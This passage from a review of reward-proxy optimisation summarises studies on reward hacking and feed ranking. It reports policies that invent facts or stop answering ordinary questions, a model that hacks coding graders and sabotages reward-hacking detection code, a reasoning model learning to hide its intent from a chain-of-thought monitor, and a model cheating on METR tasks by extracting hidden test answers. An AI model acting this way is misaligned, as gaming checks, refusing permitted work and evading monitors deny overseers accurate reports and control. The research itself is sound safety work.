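Behaviour changed greatly even though that average stayed stable. When asked about studies, laws and companies that don't exist, the policies trained against a Qwen-based proxy invented details in 97–100% of cases, up from 83–95% before training. Policies trained against a Llama-based proxy mostly stopped inventing things, but they also stopped answering. One left 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 21%, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead. Both proxies had a held-out accuracy of 79.8%,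 so accuracy did not indicate which failure to expect.

### Proxy gains against human ratings

Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, use human ratings instead of a gold model. They ask how much human-rated quality will improve if a developer optimises a given proxy slightly. If d is again the square root of the KL divergence, the gain for small d is approximately

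A·d + B·d², with A = √2 · ρ · σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the human ratings. This has the same form as the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, with B in place of −b. The correlation ρ determines only the initial slope. The curvature is

B = E[J·Z²] − ⅔ · E[J·Z] · E[Z³]

where J is an item's human rating relative to the average and Z is its proxy score in standard units. The first term is negative if items with extreme proxy scores tend to have below-average ratings, and the second corrects for skewed proxy scores.

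If σ is 1, ρ is 0.5 and the KL divergence is 0.08, the predicted gain is 0.20 with B = 0 but only 0.12 with B = −1. Two proxies with the same correlation can therefore differ considerably in how useful they are to a developer.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items in collections of rated summaries, translations and stories, then predicted the gain on the remaining items. Their prediction had a smaller error than one based on the slope alone. However, they checked it only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, and even picking the better of two responses can produce a divergence of 0.19, so the test covers the range where optimisation is least likely to go wrong. The test also reweighted existing items rather than training a policy. When the researchers did train a policy with DPO, the gain was about half what the idealised reweighting would give, and they measured it with a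 reward model rather than human ratings.

Developers could also use human ratings as spot checks during training. Wang and colleagues simulated this, using the gold reward in place of human ratings. Each response had some chance of an audit, which replaced its proxy reward with its gold reward and subtracted a penalty if the proxy had overrated it by too much. For the same expected penalty, auditing 20% of responses with a small penalty gave a win rate about four percentage points higher than auditing 2% with a large one. Random audits worked as well as audits aimed at suspicious responses. When audits were targeted, slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold for an audit, which may mean that the policy was learning to avoid audits.

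The workload would be a problem for human auditors. One of the study's ordinary training runs generated about 307,000 responses, so a 20% audit would require about 61,000 judgements.

### Learned rewards in released models

Some developers release a model at several stages of training, so researchers can see what preference training changes. Wang and colleagues examined versions of Tulu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The share of responses with structured formatting, such as headings and lists, rose by 24, 23 and 15 percentage points respectively during preference training with DPO. It stayed flat in the final stage, which used programmed checks instead of a preference signal.

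In the study's experiments, formatting accounted for up to 35% of the unsupported gain in proxy reward. The released models therefore changed in the direction the experiments would suggest. But many readers like headings and lists, so counting them doesn't show whether the answers got worse.

Some developers deal with flawed reward models by using them less. DeepSeek-AI (2025) reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that it avoided neural reward models when training R1-Zero to reason, because the model might learn to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. It instead used rules that check answers and format. It needed a learned preference reward for general helpfulness, but used it only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, after finding that longer use could lead to reward hacking. This is early stopping, but DeepSeek-AI chose the step count from experience, without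 the angle θ that Karwowski and colleagues' rule requires.

Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) describes training with rewards that included reward models made by averaging the weights of several others. This is close to an ensemble, but an averaged model gives only one score, so there is no disagreement to penalise. The report doesn't isolate the effect of the averaging.

Neither DeepSeek's nor Google's report describes training by max-min or minimax regret. This is weak evidence that the industry does not use these methods, because developers leave much of their training unpublished.

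### Programmed graders in large training runs

A programmed grader checks an answer by a fixed procedure, such as running tests on code. It does not rely on preference data, so it avoids errors in interpreting that data, but its tests can leave gaps. If a program can exit before the tests run and still register a pass, a policy can earn full reward without solving the task. Once engineers find such a gap, they can fix it more easily than they could correct a bias that raters share, but it is hard to find every gap before a policy exploits it.

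In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied what happens when a policy finds ways to hack its reward. They gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks through synthetic documents or prompts, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production runs. They chose environments they knew were vulnerable.

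The model learned to hack its rewards, as expected. It also began to misbehave on unrelated tests, including by cooperating with malicious users and reasoning about harmful goals. When researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat-style tests, but it remained misaligned when it acted as an agent.

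Three measures helped. One was to stop the model from learning the hacks, for example by penalising those that a classifier detects. Another was to make the safety training more varied. The third, *inoculation prompting*, was to tell the model in its training instructions that hacking is acceptable in this setting. This reduced the final misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still hacked more than 99% of the time.

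Inoculation prompting leaves the flawed objective in place. The policy still earns reward for work it hasn't done, and the prompt only limits what else the policy learns from this. A company that wants working code still has to fix the grader. Anthropic nevertheless said it had begun using the technique to train Claude, presumably because nobody can be sure of having found every flaw in a grader.

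The study supports the claim that hacking in realistic environments can have wider effects, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary training. The researchers had taught the model about the hacks and selected the tasks where those hacks would work.

Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) reports that both released models hard-coded answers to pass tests less often than Claude Sonnet 3.7 did in the company's reward-hacking evaluations. The rate fell by 67% for Opus 4 and 69% for Sonnet 4. These are large improvements, but comparing generations of models can't show which change in training caused them.

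Monitoring has detected hacks well but has worked badly as a training signal. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for hacks by a reasoning model in training. It caught 95% of them when it could read the model's reasoning, against 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised reasoning that the monitor flagged. With enough optimisation, the model learned to exploit the monitor, like any other proxy, by continuing to hack without writing down its intention to do so.

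### Cheating on capability tests

Frontier models still exploit programmed scorers. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that it could not reliably measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. A model's time horizon is the length of software task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

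| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

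METR considers none of the three estimates robust. Marking every cheating attempt as a failure, which seems the most natural choice, assumes that the model could not have solved the task honestly, and this may be wrong. Discarding the attempts avoids that assumption but leaves no data for some of the longest and most informative tasks.

The result shows that a model from OpenAI, which has studied the problem for years, still exploits scorers. It doesn't show that any particular defence failed, because METR doesn't describe how OpenAI trained the model against hacking, and there is no version without those measures to compare. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording affect how often models cheat.

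METR was somewhat reassured that the model misbehaved so openly. It credits OpenAI with not training against the model's written reasoning, monitoring internal use extensively and sharing incidents. If a future model showed far less of this behaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection. Baker and colleagues' experiment makes that concern reasonable, so a fall in detected hacks could mean either that models hack less or that they hide it better. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

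### Changing what a feed rewards

Social media offers better evidence about people, because researchers can change what users see and ask them about it. In their survey of Twitter users, Milli and colleagues also compared tweets selected by the platform's ranking with those in the chronological feed. The ranked tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Readers felt worse about those opponents after reading the ranked tweets (by 0.17).

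The researchers then simulated a different objective by keeping, from the roughly twenty tweets each user had rated, the ten that the user most wanted to see. This feed contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's, mainly because it showed fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated tweets by favouring the less hostile ones, they greatly reduced hostility without showing users more from their own side.

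Asking people what they want can therefore correct one error in the objective and leave another, because people may want to see their opponents insulted. The test also covered only tweets that one of Twitter's two feeds had already selected, whereas a platform could choose from far more.

For a field experiment on X, described in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered users' feeds as they loaded. A language model identified political posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. The extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feed. The experiment ran during the 2024 American election campaign, with three days of unchanged feeds followed by a week of treatment.

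The 2024 preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* reports these effects for the 1,256 people who completed the study. Anger, sadness and warmth towards the other party are each scored from 0 to 100.

| Difference from control | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
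| Warmth towards the other party, after the study | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The effects on warmth are small, and their confidence intervals barely exclude zero (0.15 to 4.06 for fewer hostile posts). Piccardi and colleagues compare them to about three years of change in American attitudes. The effects on emotions had faded by the final survey. Still, participants were randomly assigned and most didn't notice a difference in their feed, so this is good evidence that ranking affects how users feel.

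The effect on engagement is less clear. The preprint found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts, but according to The Decoder's report on the published study, people with less hostile feeds spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. Even a small loss of engagement could matter to a company that earns money from attention.

Neither study observed a feedback loop. Milli and colleagues compared feeds at a single moment. Piccardi and colleagues describe a loop in which engagement trains the ranker to show more similar posts, but only as a hypothesis from earlier work. Their extension reordered posts after X had chosen them, and they did not measure whether X's ranker later adapted to the users' new behaviour.

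Longer experiments come closer to showing a feedback loop. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned users to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the ranked feed increased engagement and moved political opinions in a conservative direction. It also led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off. This lasting change in whom people follow is one part of a feedback loop, and it confirms Milli and colleagues' warning that ranking can also shape the chronological feed.

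Other trials suggest that users can accept a changed objective for some time. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month test of a feed that gave less weight to toxic posts and to people who post very often. Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. The organisers of a six-month ranking experiment report in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that polarisation fell without a loss of engagement. They call the effects of such a change permanent and potentially compounding, partly because journalists and politicians might adapt what they write to a new ranking. Six months is too short to show that the effects are permanent, and the effect on what journalists and politicians write is a prediction.

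Testing the whole loop would require a platform's cooperation. The platform would have to give separate communities different ranking objectives, retrain each ranker on its own community's behaviour, and follow readers and authors for months. Each community would also need its own authors, to avoid the leakage that can spoil a holdout.
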